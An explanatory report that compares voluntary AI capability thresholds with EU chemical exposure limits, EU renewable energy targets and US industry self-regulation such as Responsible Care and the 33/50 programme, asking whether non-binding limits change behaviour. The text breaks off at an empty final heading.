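# Non-binding thresholds for AI capabilities: are they followed in practice?

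## What is an indicative threshold, and when is it only ceremonial?

An indicative threshold is a level at which others expect a company or government to act, although no law requires it to. For example, a health ministry may advise a weekly limit on drinking, but exceeding it is legal. Most limits on dangerous AI abilities began as indicative thresholds. Since 2023, several AI companies have published safety frameworks that name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, and promise safeguards or a halt if a model has them. Some governments have since attached legal duties to AI thresholds. People still disagree a good deal about what the voluntary ones are worth. A company may keep to its threshold, rewrite it once it becomes burdensome, or ignore it without changing the text, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell which has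 happened.

### What the thresholds measure

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A capability threshold is a stated ability of the model itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a developer promises to add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a conditional promise is called an if-then commitment.

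A risk threshold is a limit on harm, stated as a likelihood and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

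Thresholds that track harm more closely are harder to measure. A developer can forecast the compute for a training run before it starts, but compute is a poor indicator of danger. Capability tests are a better indicator, and risk estimates would be the best if they were reliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for extra safeguards, and risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. They also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to underestimate risk. Companies surely have a similar incentive to run capability tests half-heartedly.

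The terminology is not settled. Bengio and colleagues apply "risk threshold" to almost any line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, including lines that depend on compute or on a model's reach. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD blog post about an expert workshop, notes that there are no universally accepted definitions, and that people differ on whether a capability threshold includes the promised response or only the level of ability. The difference matters because a company that means only the level can truthfully say it has thresholds without having promised to do anything when a model crosses one. The workshop's organisers listed what should be done when that happens as an open question.

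### What "non-binding" can mean

People who call a threshold non-binding may mean that no public authority chose the number, that nobody has to respond when a model reaches it, or that nothing happens to a company that fails to respond. One of these can be true when another is false, as four common cases show.

| Case | Who sets the number? | Must anyone respond? | What follows if they do not? |
|---|---|---|---|
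| A company's own promise | The company, which can also change it | Only on the company's word | Criticism, lost trust, perhaps resignations |
| A government guideline | The government, or the company if the guideline only asks for a threshold | No, though officials may ask for reasons | Official displeasure, perhaps a stricter law later |
| A legal presumption that can be rebutted | The legislature | Yes: accept the duties or show why they should not apply | A penalty for doing neither |
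| A legal limit | The legislature or a regulator | Yes | A fine, a lost licence or prosecution |

Government guidelines for AI are weaker than their place in the table suggests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that companies define their "risk tolerances", and a British policy paper recommends risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues found little guidance in either on how to set them, so companies still choose the numbers themselves.

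The EU's compute threshold is a rebuttable presumption, so calling it a limit is misleading. Training a model past 10^25 FLOP does not break the law, but the developer then takes on extra, legally binding duties unless it can persuade the European Commission that the model does not pose the risks that this amount of compute roughly indicates.

It matters who sets a threshold mostly because the same party can usually change it. A company can rewrite its own framework quickly, whereas a legislature may need years. This delay makes mistakes harder to correct, but it also makes it harder to drop a threshold just because it is inconvenient.

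The table describes only the formal position, which doesn't settle how people behave. Drivers ignore a speed limit on an empty road with no cameras, and a company may scrupulously keep a voluntary promise if its staff and customers are watching. Researchers have studied this gap between formal position and daily conduct, and most of their work predates any AI threshold.

### Ceremonial adoption

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that modern organisations adopt elaborate rules, plans and departments because the surrounding society regards them as proper. These structures are supposed to coordinate the work, but researchers kept finding that the work did not follow them. A firm with the expected rules looks responsible, so it attracts money and support more easily and is safer from accusations of negligence, whether or not the rules improve anything.

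Their smallest example is No Smoking signs, which a large organisation needs to avoid charges of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". Another example is an economic forecast that nobody in the company reads or believes. It still reassures investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. An organisation adopts a rule ceremonially when it takes on the rule for the approval it brings, while its conduct, or the risk the rule is meant to reduce, stays the same.

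An organisation that needs both outside approval and the freedom to work as it likes has to separate its formal rules from its actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It states its goals vaguely and hides data on its performance. A hospital, for example, may count the patients it treats rather than those it cures. Inspection becomes a formality, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often prefer to accept credentials at face value. For an AI threshold, the corresponding signs would be a level too vague for any test result to clearly reach, or a test that the company runs and marks itself without outside observers.

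Meyer and Rowan expected more ceremony where output is hard to appraise, as in schools. Survival there depends more on confidence and on having the right structures, whereas efficiency decides which organisations survive when customers can easily judge the output. An AI company is in both positions. Its customers notice bad code the same day, but hardly anyone can judge how well it guards against a rare catastrophe, because nothing happens when it succeeds. The theory would therefore predict ceremony in the part of the business that capability thresholds cover. This is only a prediction, because the 1977 article is theoretical and leaves its propositions for others to test.

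A threshold can be ceremonial without anyone being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organisations act in good faith, and that those who commit themselves to the façade often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms under identical pressure let policy and practice diverge in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms responded locally, without coordination across the company, some gaps were intentional but others were not. An AI company could likewise fail to test against its threshold without anyone deciding to cheat, if a policy team writes the threshold and a product team with a launch date has no budget for the tests.

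A ceremonial rule can still be useful. Some smokers will put out a cigarette when they see a no-smoking sign, even if no one enforces it. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations do worse overall.

### When a company follows the rule and the risk remains

Researchers long focused mainly on the policy-practice gap, in which people do not follow a rule that exists on paper. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this focus had obscured a more common and more consequential problem, the means-ends gap, in which people follow the rule, often at some expense, but doing so does little to achieve its purpose. The purpose of an AI threshold is to reduce a particular risk, and a company could run every test and install every safeguard its framework calls for without reducing that risk.

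Bromley and Powell expected that when organisations try to monitor activities whose results are obscure, their internal structures would grow more complex, reform would never end, and resources would drift away from the main goal. These effects look like diligence. A company that publishes a new version of its framework every few months may be learning quickly, or it may be stuck in perpetual reform, and readers can't tell which from the number of versions.

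Counting adopters has the same weakness. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 non-profit organisations around San Francisco about strategic planning and found that 93 had a plan or were writing their first. That count doesn't capture how enormously the documents called "strategic plans" varied, or how differently organisations used them. Some became fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice.

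Pressure to close the policy-practice gap can even widen the means-ends gap. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) makes this argument about voluntary sustainability standards, where it is hard to see what adopters do, what causes what, and what the results are. AI testing is at least as opaque. A fixed list of test questions makes compliance easy to check, but a company may honestly keep passing the test long after the results have stopped reflecting what a novice could do with the model.

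### Compliance, revision and stalled implementation

Compliance means the company does what it promised, in the order it promised. If the framework requires a safeguard before release, an observer would want to see a dated test result, then the safeguard in operation, then the release, with the wording of the promise unchanged throughout. Compliance can include precautionary classification, in which a company treats a model as having reached a threshold because its tests cannot rule that out.

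Revision means that the company changes the threshold or the response attached to it. Comparing two dated versions of the text with the dates of the test results provides the evidence. Revision can be reasonable, since a threshold guessed at in 2023 probably ought to change. But a company can close the gap between policy and practice by raising its practice to the policy or by lowering the policy to its practice, and the two will match equally well afterwards. Meyer and Rowan listed promising reform among the partial solutions for an organisation whose rules do not fit its work, but they argued that such a promise concedes that the present structure is not valid.

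Implementation has stalled when a company keeps the wording of its threshold but does not run the tests, or never defines the next level. This is the hardest outcome to establish because the evidence is that something has not happened, and without a deadline no one can show that it is late. Outsiders also can't easily tell stalled work from work kept secret. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that external assessments of whether companies keep to their frameworks remained limited, partly because little information was public and there were no standardised external audits.

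A threshold that no model has approached yields none of these outcomes. A company with such a threshold has complied with it only trivially, because the company has never had to act on it.

### The counterfactual test

Even when a company clearly complies with a threshold, the threshold may have had no effect. It had an effect only if the company would have acted differently without it.

An invented company, Tarn, has promised not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until a filter blocks requests for such help. Tarn plans a release for 1 March, but on 10 February its testers find that the new model has reached this threshold. Tarn installs the filter and releases the model on 1 April, 31 days late. This is compliance, because all the dates are public and the testing and the filter both came before the release.

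Now suppose that a data centre was under repair, so Tarn could not have served the model before 20 March anyway. The repair accounts for 19 of the 31 days and leaves at most 12 for the threshold. Suppose also that a large customer had refused to sign without the same filter, and that Tarn would have held the release for that contract. Then the threshold may account for none of the 31 days, although the public record would be the same in each version of the story.

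An observer can also make the opposite error. If Tarn's engineers had seen in October that the model would probably reach the threshold, they might have built the filter over the winter and released on time. An observer who counts delays would record zero, although the threshold had redirected months of work. Alternatively, Tarn may have chosen a threshold at which it would have stopped anyway, so that compliance required no sacrifice and revealed very little.

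Better evidence would be internal, such as a release schedule from before the test, or minutes of a meeting in which someone argued for an immediate release and lost because of the threshold. It would help somewhat to compare Tarn's decision with how it handled a similar result before it had a framework, or with what a rival without a threshold did, though rivals differ in many other respects. The most persuasive case would be one in which Tarn waited even though the servers were ready, no customer had asked for a filter, and a competitor had just launched. Outsiders will rarely know this much, and will often have only the public dates and an explanation from the company, which has a stake in how its decision is seen.

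Finally, suppose the threshold did cause the whole delay, but the filter catches a blunt request and misses the same request when a user splits it into harmless-looking steps. Tarn passes the counterfactual test because the threshold changed its conduct. It still has a means-ends gap because the novice gets the answer a month later.

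## How do governments respond to indicative and to binding limits?

Outsiders seldom know enough to say what a company would have done without its threshold. Governments are easier to study because they publish their limits. The European Union is a particularly good example because it sets both indicative and binding limits for chemicals that workers breathe, and it used indicative targets for renewable energy for most of a decade before replacing them with binding ones.

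### How the EU sets limits on chemicals at work

An occupational exposure limit is a maximum concentration of a substance in workplace air, usually averaged over an eight-hour day. The EU publishes some limits as indicative and others as binding, and it derives the two kinds differently.

Indicative limits are based on health evidence. According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's agency for safety and health at work, scientists collect the available studies of a substance, identify the harm that matters most, and derive the limit from the highest dose at which the studies found no such harm. The EU therefore normally sets an indicative limit only if a substance has a safe level. The European Commission publishes these limits in directives, which are EU laws that member states must write into their own law, typically within 18 months.

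For a binding limit, officials also weigh what industry can technically achieve and what it would cost. The limit then has to pass the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Most carcinogens can only have a binding limit. If any exposure carries some risk of cancer, toxicologists can't identify a safe level, and someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

A binding limit isn't necessarily a safe one. *Occupational Exposure Limits (OELs) and the Carcinogens and Mutagens Directive* (2020), a briefing from the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the example of ethylene oxide. At its binding limit of 1.8 milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³), about 4 in every 1,000 workers exposed throughout their working lives would develop cancer as a result. For chromium VI compounds, the Commission proposed a limit of 0.025 mg/m³, at which about 1 in 10 workers would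 develop cancer. Parliament had the limit lowered to 0.005 mg/m³, but a transitional limit of 0.010 mg/m³ applied until January 2025, and the proposed 0.025 mg/m³ applied to welding until the same date.

The EU has also been slow to set binding limits. Its directive on carcinogens set one for benzene in 1997 and others for hardwood dust and vinyl chloride in 1999, but the EU added no more until 2017. Over the same 18 years, the Commission issued four lists of indicative limits. Binding limits require agreement between Parliament and the member governments, which probably explains part of the difference, although limits are also harder to set for carcinogens.

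### A duty to respond without a fixed number

Article 3 of Directive 98/24/EC, the EU law on chemical risks at work, requires national governments to set a national limit wherever there is an EU limit, whether binding or indicative. If the EU limit is binding, the national limit must also be binding and must be the same or lower. If the EU limit is indicative, the government must take it into account but may choose a different number, and it decides, according to its own law and practice, what legal force the national limit has.

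Suppose the EU sets an indicative limit of 10 mg/m³ for a solvent. State A sets its national limit at 5, state B at 10 and state C at 20. All three have complied, as long as each took the EU value into account. A fourth state that sets no limit has broken EU law. If the EU limit had been binding, state C would have broken the law as well.

Employers, unlike governments, are judged against the national limit. Suppose state C makes its limit of 20 mg/m³ enforceable, while state A treats its limit of 5 as guidance. A factory in C with 15 mg/m³ in the air is within the national limit, although well above the EU figure, but the authorities can penalise it if the level reaches 25. A factory in A with 8 mg/m³ is over the national limit, but the authorities can't penalise it for that alone. The state with the stricter number may therefore constrain its employers less. In C, the EU value has also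 led to a limit that binds every employer, even though it didn't require governments to adopt a particular number.

The number is therefore only indicative, but the duty to respond to it is binding. Article 3 also requires a government that introduces or revises a limit to inform the Commission and the other member states and send them the relevant scientific and technical data. The Commission must assess how governments have taken its indicative values into account. State C can keep its limit of 20, but not without scrutiny from the Commission. These duties make an indicative EU limit considerably stronger than a threshold an AI company has written for itself.

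The phrase "taking into account" weakens the requirement because Article 3 does not define how seriously a government must consider the EU value. A ministry could look at the figure briefly, keep its existing limit and claim to have complied.

### Did national limits move towards the EU's?

Schenk, Hansson and colleagues (2008), in *Are occupational exposure limits becoming more alike within the European Union?*, compared the limits of Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom with those of the EU for 102 substances on the EU list. By then the EU had set 100 indicative limits and only five binding ones, so the study tested almost entirely indicative limits. The researchers also had older national lists, the earliest from 1993, for every country except Estonia and France.

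For each substance they divided the national limit by the EU limit, then took the geometric mean of these ratios to measure how strict the country was overall. A country can be as strict as the EU on average and still differ from it on every substance, so they also calculated a similarity score, which equals 1 only when every limit matches. For this score they inverted every ratio above 1 before averaging. If a country has three limits with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2, their geometric mean is 1, but the similarity score averages 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which gives about 0.63.

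The countries' limits still differed considerably. Polish limits were on average 19% below the EU's and Estonian limits about 10% above, so Estonia allowed roughly 35% more exposure than Poland. Similarity ranged from 0.60 in Sweden to 0.86 in Estonia. Of the 95 substances that the EU and at least five of the countries regulated, only seven had the same limit on every list. But similarity tended to rise over time, and Schenk and colleagues concluded that national limits were converging towards the EU's.

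This trend is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Schenk and colleagues compared every national list with the EU list as it stood in 2006. The largest batch of EU limits dates from February 2006, and the newest national lists in the study are from 2005, so governments could not have been obeying that directive, although some may have anticipated it. The researchers also note that the EU tends to choose substances that several countries already regulate, so the lists may be similar partly because the EU followed its members.

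A better test is the 55 limits that countries added at least a year after the EU had regulated the same substance.

| Country | Limits added after the EU's | Similarity of the added limits | Similarity of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 11 | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| Germany | 5 | 0.660 | 0.746 |
| Poland | 27 | 0.799 | 0.665 |
| Sweden | 10 | 0.725 | 0.604 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

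In every country except Germany, the added limits were closer to the EU's than the country's list as a whole was. Finland and the UK adopted the EU values. In Poland and Sweden, the average ratio of the added limits equals their similarity score, which can happen only if none of them was higher than the EU's. So in four of the five countries, covering 50 limits, governments apparently treated the EU values as a ceiling even though they were free to exceed them. That is striking compliance with a non-binding limit, though the sample is small. Schenk and colleagues caution that they could not tell whether harmonisation caused the general convergence without examining each country's motives.

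A country that follows the EU's indicative limit can end up protecting workers less than before. Among the 88 substances on which the lists disagreed, the EU's value matched the highest on any list for 47 and the lowest for only 19. Schenk and colleagues worried that countries that copied the EU's values without adjustment would raise their limits, reversing a long tendency for limits to fall as knowledge improved.

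The closest comparison for a binding limit is lead. Schenk and colleagues cite a study of 14 member states in which most national limits for lead in air matched the EU's binding value and five were stricter. As one would expect, a binding limit seems to produce more uniformity.

Later evidence on convergence is thinner. *Measurements of Hazardous Air Pollutants in Communities Necessitate Review of Air Quality* mentions a review that found about 1,400 compounds with a limit in at least one member state, but no harmonised set of limits across the EU. Most of those compounds have no EU limit, so the finding is weak evidence of how governments respond to one.

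Countries can also change their limits without an EU limit to follow. Finland cut its limit for quartz dust from 0.2 to 0.05 mg/m³ in 2007, ten years before the EU adopted a binding limit of 0.1 mg/m³ for crystalline silica. *Exposure to Quartz in Finnish Workplaces Declined during the First Six Years* notes that limits in some European countries became more alike around the time of a voluntary industry agreement on the dust. Some of the convergence that Schenk and colleagues measured might likewise have happened without EU limits.

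This evidence covers only what governments wrote down. Schenk and colleagues did not study enforcement and warn against drawing conclusions about actual working conditions. *Occupational exposure limits and REACH requirements in workplace risk management* cites earlier research that linked statutory limits with lower exposure, so legal limits probably do have some effect in workplaces. However, that finding does not compare statutory limits with advisory ones.

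### Why unions wanted binding limits, and what they disliked about them

By late 2020 the EU had binding limits for 25 carcinogens or groups of carcinogens, but trade unions and several member states wanted at least 50. The European Trade Union Confederation argued that national limits for the same substance often differed, leaving workers in some countries much less protected than in others. It said that only a binding limit would oblige every state to meet a common minimum. A common minimum also makes it harder for a country to attract industry by protecting its workers less.

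Binding limits were also preferable for carcinogens because the EU reserves indicative limits for substances with a safe level, so the realistic alternative for many carcinogens was no EU limit at all. The campaign has had some success. According to OSHwiki, the list had grown to 41 binding limits after the amendments of 2017 to 2024, by which time the directive also covered substances that harm reproduction.

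The same ETUC briefing says employers have no incentive to go below a binding limit. The law does require them to reduce exposure to carcinogens as far below the limit as is technically possible. But while an employer can show that it meets the limit by taking air samples, it can argue for years about what is technically possible. In practice, the legal maximum easily becomes the level employers aim for.

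Some member states have responded by making employers draw up an action plan. ETUC wanted this throughout the EU, as part of each employer's risk assessment, so that workers and inspectors could see how the employer was meeting its duty to minimise exposure. Germany and the Netherlands use two levels of risk instead of a single limit. The upper level is 4 additional cancers per 1,000 workers over a working life, and the lower can be as little as 4 per 100,000. An employer's obligations depend on whether exposure is above the upper level, below the lower one or between the two, so an employer just under the upper level still has to take further measures. An AI threshold has the same defect as a single limit if a model that scores just below it needs no additional safeguards.

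### Renewable energy, from indicative to binding targets

The EU's renewable energy targets allow a comparison that the chemical limits do not, because the EU changed their legal force partway through. Unlike the chemical limits, they are minimums. A 2001 directive gave each member state an indicative target for the share of its electricity to come from renewable sources by 2010. Together these targets came to 21% for the EU. A 2003 directive set reference values of 2% for 2005 and 5.75% for 2010 for the share of transport fuel to come from renewable sources, which in practice meant biofuels. Heating had no target of its own.

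Sources disagree on whether the EU met its 2010 target for renewable electricity. Renewable Energy Magazine's *Renewables share rises slightly across Europe* reported a share of 19.8% in 2010, using data from the monitoring project EurObserv'ER. *EU met its 2010 Renewable electricity target* (2012), a press release from the European Wind Energy Association, claimed that the EU had reached 21%, and used the claim to call for an ambitious 2030 target. The EU came close even by the lower figure, but the total depended heavily on a few countries. The European Commission's *Renewable energy progress report* (2013) found that 15 of the 27 member states had missed their own electricity targets and 22 had missed their transport targets.

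Biofuels had already fallen short of the EU's reference value in 2005. The reference value was a 2% share, but governments set themselves targets that amounted to 1.4% and achieved 1%. Comparing the result only with governments' own targets would miss more than half of the shortfall.

The European Commission decided that renewable energy targets needed legal force. Its *Renewable Energy Road Map* (2007) blamed slow progress partly on the lack of binding targets. It argued that national policies had proved vulnerable to changing political priorities, and that long-term mandatory targets would give investors the stability they needed. *The Renewable Energy Progress Report* (2009) also gave the "merely indicative nature" of the national targets as a possible reason for slow progress.

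These reasons deserve some caution, since the Commission was arguing for a law that it had proposed and would enforce. The Road Map also lists many other obstacles: renewable energy was often more expensive, fossil fuel prices left out the cost of pollution, permits were slow, and grid access was poor. Energy consumption had also grown more than expected, which made any percentage target harder to reach. A binding target does not remove these obstacles, though it may give a government more reason to remove them.

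The Road Map also contains evidence in favour of indicative targets. Renewable electricity, which had indicative targets from 2001, clearly grew. Biofuels, which had them from 2003, had begun to grow solidly, while renewable heating grew slowly. Indicative targets may well have been better than none. However, the electricity directive also required governments to simplify permits and improve access to the grid, and these duties could have produced the growth in renewable electricity without any target.

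The Commission could take governments to court over such duties. It started 61 legal proceedings under the electricity directive from 2004 onward and 62 under the biofuels directive from 2005 onward. Many of the biofuels cases concerned governments that had failed to report or to set a proper national target. As with the chemical limits, governments could lawfully miss the number but had to take it into account.

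The 2009 directive replaced the indicative targets with binding national ones, intended to bring renewables to 20% of all energy consumption by 2020. The EU reached 22.1%, according to the European Environment Agency. Bioenergy International, citing official statistics, reported that 26 of the 27 member states had met their targets. France was the exception, reaching 19.1% against a target of 23.0%. In 2010, only 12 of the 27 had met their indicative targets for electricity.

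### What else could explain the difference?

The jump from 12 states to 26 overstates the effect of legal force. The first figure concerns electricity and the second all energy. Solar panels became much cheaper in between, and the Covid-19 pandemic raised the renewable share in 2020 by cutting total energy consumption. The 2009 targets may also have been more realistic, because they took account of each country's starting point and potential. According to the European Environment Agency's *Share of renewable electricity in gross electricity consumption in EU-27 in 2006*, Austria and Sweden had made their 2001 targets conditional on the climate, which affects hydropower, and Sweden thought 52% was a more realistic target for itself.

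The pace of growth changed less than the number of successes. Eurostat (2012), the EU's statistical office, put the renewable share of all energy at 8.5% in 2005 and 12.5% in 2010, a rise of 0.8 percentage points a year. The share then rose to 22.1% in 2020, or about 0.96 points a year. The comparison is rough, because the binding directive was already in force by 2010 and the 2020 figure excludes the UK, but it suggests that growth sped up only modestly.

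Good compliance with binding limits may be partly due to those limits being easier to meet, because the EU did not choose at random which limits to make binding in either field. It made chemical limits binding mostly for carcinogens, whose dangers would attract attention anyway, and it considered feasibility when setting the numbers, which makes them easier to meet. It made energy targets binding later, when the technology was better.

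The clearest sign that legal force mattered is that some governments about to miss their binding targets acquired surplus renewable energy from other states on paper, through what the EU calls statistical transfers. The 2001 directive had already allowed a state to arrange to count another state's renewable electricity towards its own target, but by 2009 none had done so. Energy Monitor's *EU doubles its renewable energy share since 2004* reports that the Netherlands, which had been at only 7.4% in 2018, relied on Denmark for its last 3%. A government has little reason to do this unless missing the target would have consequences. The transfer closed the gap between the Dutch figure and the Dutch target but did not change the country's own energy supply.

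A binding target still depends on someone being willing to enforce it. In 2013, offshoreWIND.biz's *European Commission Releases Renewable Energy Progress Report* reprinted a warning that missing a binding target could lead to legal proceedings. France then missed its renewable energy target, and Rinnovabili, an Italian trade publication, estimated that the shortfall might cost it half a billion euros. Energynomics, a Romanian trade publication, later reported that France was still refusing to make up the difference with a transfer.

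For 2030, the EU has kept a binding renewable energy target of 42.5% for the Union as a whole but dropped binding national targets, a decision the campaign group CAN Europe wanted it to reconsider. The Commission has urged France to contribute by aiming for at least 44%. Its legal pressure on France concerns a different obligation, writing the latest renewable energy directive into national law. Argus Media's *France lagging on renewables directive* (2026) reported that the Commission gave France two months to finish doing so, after which it may begin court proceedings.

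## How do companies respond to standards that carry no penalty?

Even an indicative EU limit comes with legal duties, and the Commission can take a government to court for ignoring them. A company that breaks a voluntary code usually faces no such legal action. The best evidence on how companies behave under such codes comes from the United States, where factories have each had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, since 1987. Researchers can therefore compare what companies promised with what they reported releasing.

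### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered, because most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to accept to stay in the association.

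The chemical industry's Responsible Care code contained more than 100 management practices but no required results. Its section on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The industry association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one.

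King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally release given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, or had high releases for their size and sector. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by a small margin of about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. This result comes from comparing different companies. When King and Lenox looked at whether companies changed after joining or leaving, the estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

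The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over this period, and its yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990. The rate rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that the code may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not signed it. Lenox later told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

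They attribute the members' poor performance to the code's lack of sanctions, which attracts companies that want the protection of membership without being forced to follow the code. Membership makes a dirty company harder to tell from a clean one, and after an accident the company can argue that it was following accepted practice.

This explanation fits the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 better than it fits the founding members. Many founding members presumably belonged to the trade association already and acquired the code with their membership. The later companies knew about the code when they joined, and they too were dirtier than those that stayed out, though the link between pollution and joining was weaker. King and Lenox also allow that members may have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

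### Selection bias

Comparing members with non-members is misleading if the companies that join would have behaved differently anyway, a problem economists call selection bias. Suppose companies that join a programme cut their pollution by 40%, while the others cut theirs by 25%. The programme appears to have cut members' pollution by an extra 15 percentage points. But if the joiners were already on course to cut by 35%, because they had ordered cleaner equipment before anyone invited them to join, the programme added only 5 points.

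| | Cut with the programme in place | Cut without any programme | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Non-joiners | 25% | 25% | None |

In that case, the programme accounts for 5 percentage points of the cut, and the other 10 reflect a difference between the two groups of companies. A joiner that used to release 100 tonnes a year would now release 60, but it would have released 65 without the programme. An official who credits the programme with the whole 40% cut exaggerates its effect eightfold.

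The simple comparison can also understate the programme's effect. If the joiners were struggling polluters that would have managed only 20% by themselves, the programme achieved 20 percentage points. Nobody can observe what the joiners would have done without the programme, so researchers have to estimate it.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, estimates the effect of joining Responsible Care on a plant's pollution by using political pressure on other plants with the same owner. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey may make Dow more willing to sign the code, but it gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If plants like the Louisiana one become cleaner when pressure elsewhere brings their owners into the code, the code is probably responsible. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant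 does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

The final analysis covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, also found no reduction, this time in pollution per employee, but only some versions of its analysis showed an increase, of 7–9%. The evidence that membership failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

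### Accidents, and the arrival of outside auditors

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, the estimate dropped to 0.66. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the method, but both estimates suggest that the code reduced accidents.

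A code might reduce accidents but not pollution because a company suffers much of the harm when its own plant explodes, whereas its neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine releases. Accidents were also what had ruined the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry had set up Responsible Care. Members therefore had a common interest in preventing accidents, and they gained some protection from one another's accidents even if they did nothing about pollution.

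The association, which had become the American Chemistry Council, announced an overhaul of the code in 2002. By then, laws and regulations covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to an early draft of a study of the reform by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by independent auditors, with audits to be completed by the end of 2007.

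Two studies found that third-party certification made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

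The most likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard set no level of emissions. A company could run such a system faithfully, pass its audit and pollute as much as before. Better auditing of the same rule would not have closed this gap between running the system and reducing pollution.

### The 33/50 programme

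The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a voluntary programme in 1991. It wrote to chief executives and asked them to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. In 1988, these releases and transfers totalled 1.49 billion pounds, according to the EPA (1995).

Over several years, the EPA invited about 8,100 companies to join a voluntary pollution-reduction program. Only about 1,300 agreed, but they had produced more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. Companies did not have to set numerical targets and faced no penalty for dropping out. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) write in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* that the EPA offered only good publicity, certificates and a chance to share information about cleaner technology.

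In its final record of the programme, the EPA (1999) reported that it had exceeded its goals, with the 50% cut achieved in 1994, a year early.

But the programme started three years after its baseline, so cuts made in 1989 and 1990 counted towards its goals even though no company could yet have joined. In 1994, the US General Accounting Office's *Toxic Substances* acknowledged a 40% reduction but concluded that not all of it could be attributed to the programme. Releases and transfers of the target chemicals fell by another 9% between 1995 and 1996, after the programme had ended. This suggests that other causes contributed, although equipment installed for the programme may have helped.

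Studies that try to isolate the 33/50 programme's effect disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating chemical companies reduced their releases by more than non-participants. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 parent companies that had joined, comparing plants that had made their own commitment with plants that had not. Releases fell at these plants, but a plant's participation was not associated with the fall. Bi and Khanna (2012) also studied individual plants and did find a significant reduction.

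The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. Bi and Khanna included plants whose parent companies had never joined, whereas Vidovic and Khanna left them out to remove the effect of publicity, which went to the parent company. Vidovic and Khanna's design therefore tests only whether joining leads a plant to cut its releases when it has nothing extra to gain from joining. If a chief executive signed up and then ordered every plant to cut its releases, the programme would have worked, but plants that had joined and plants that had not would have looked alike. So their study does not show that the programme as a whole failed. The programme probably caused some of the reduction, though much less than the headline figure.

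### The public inventory and the threat of regulation

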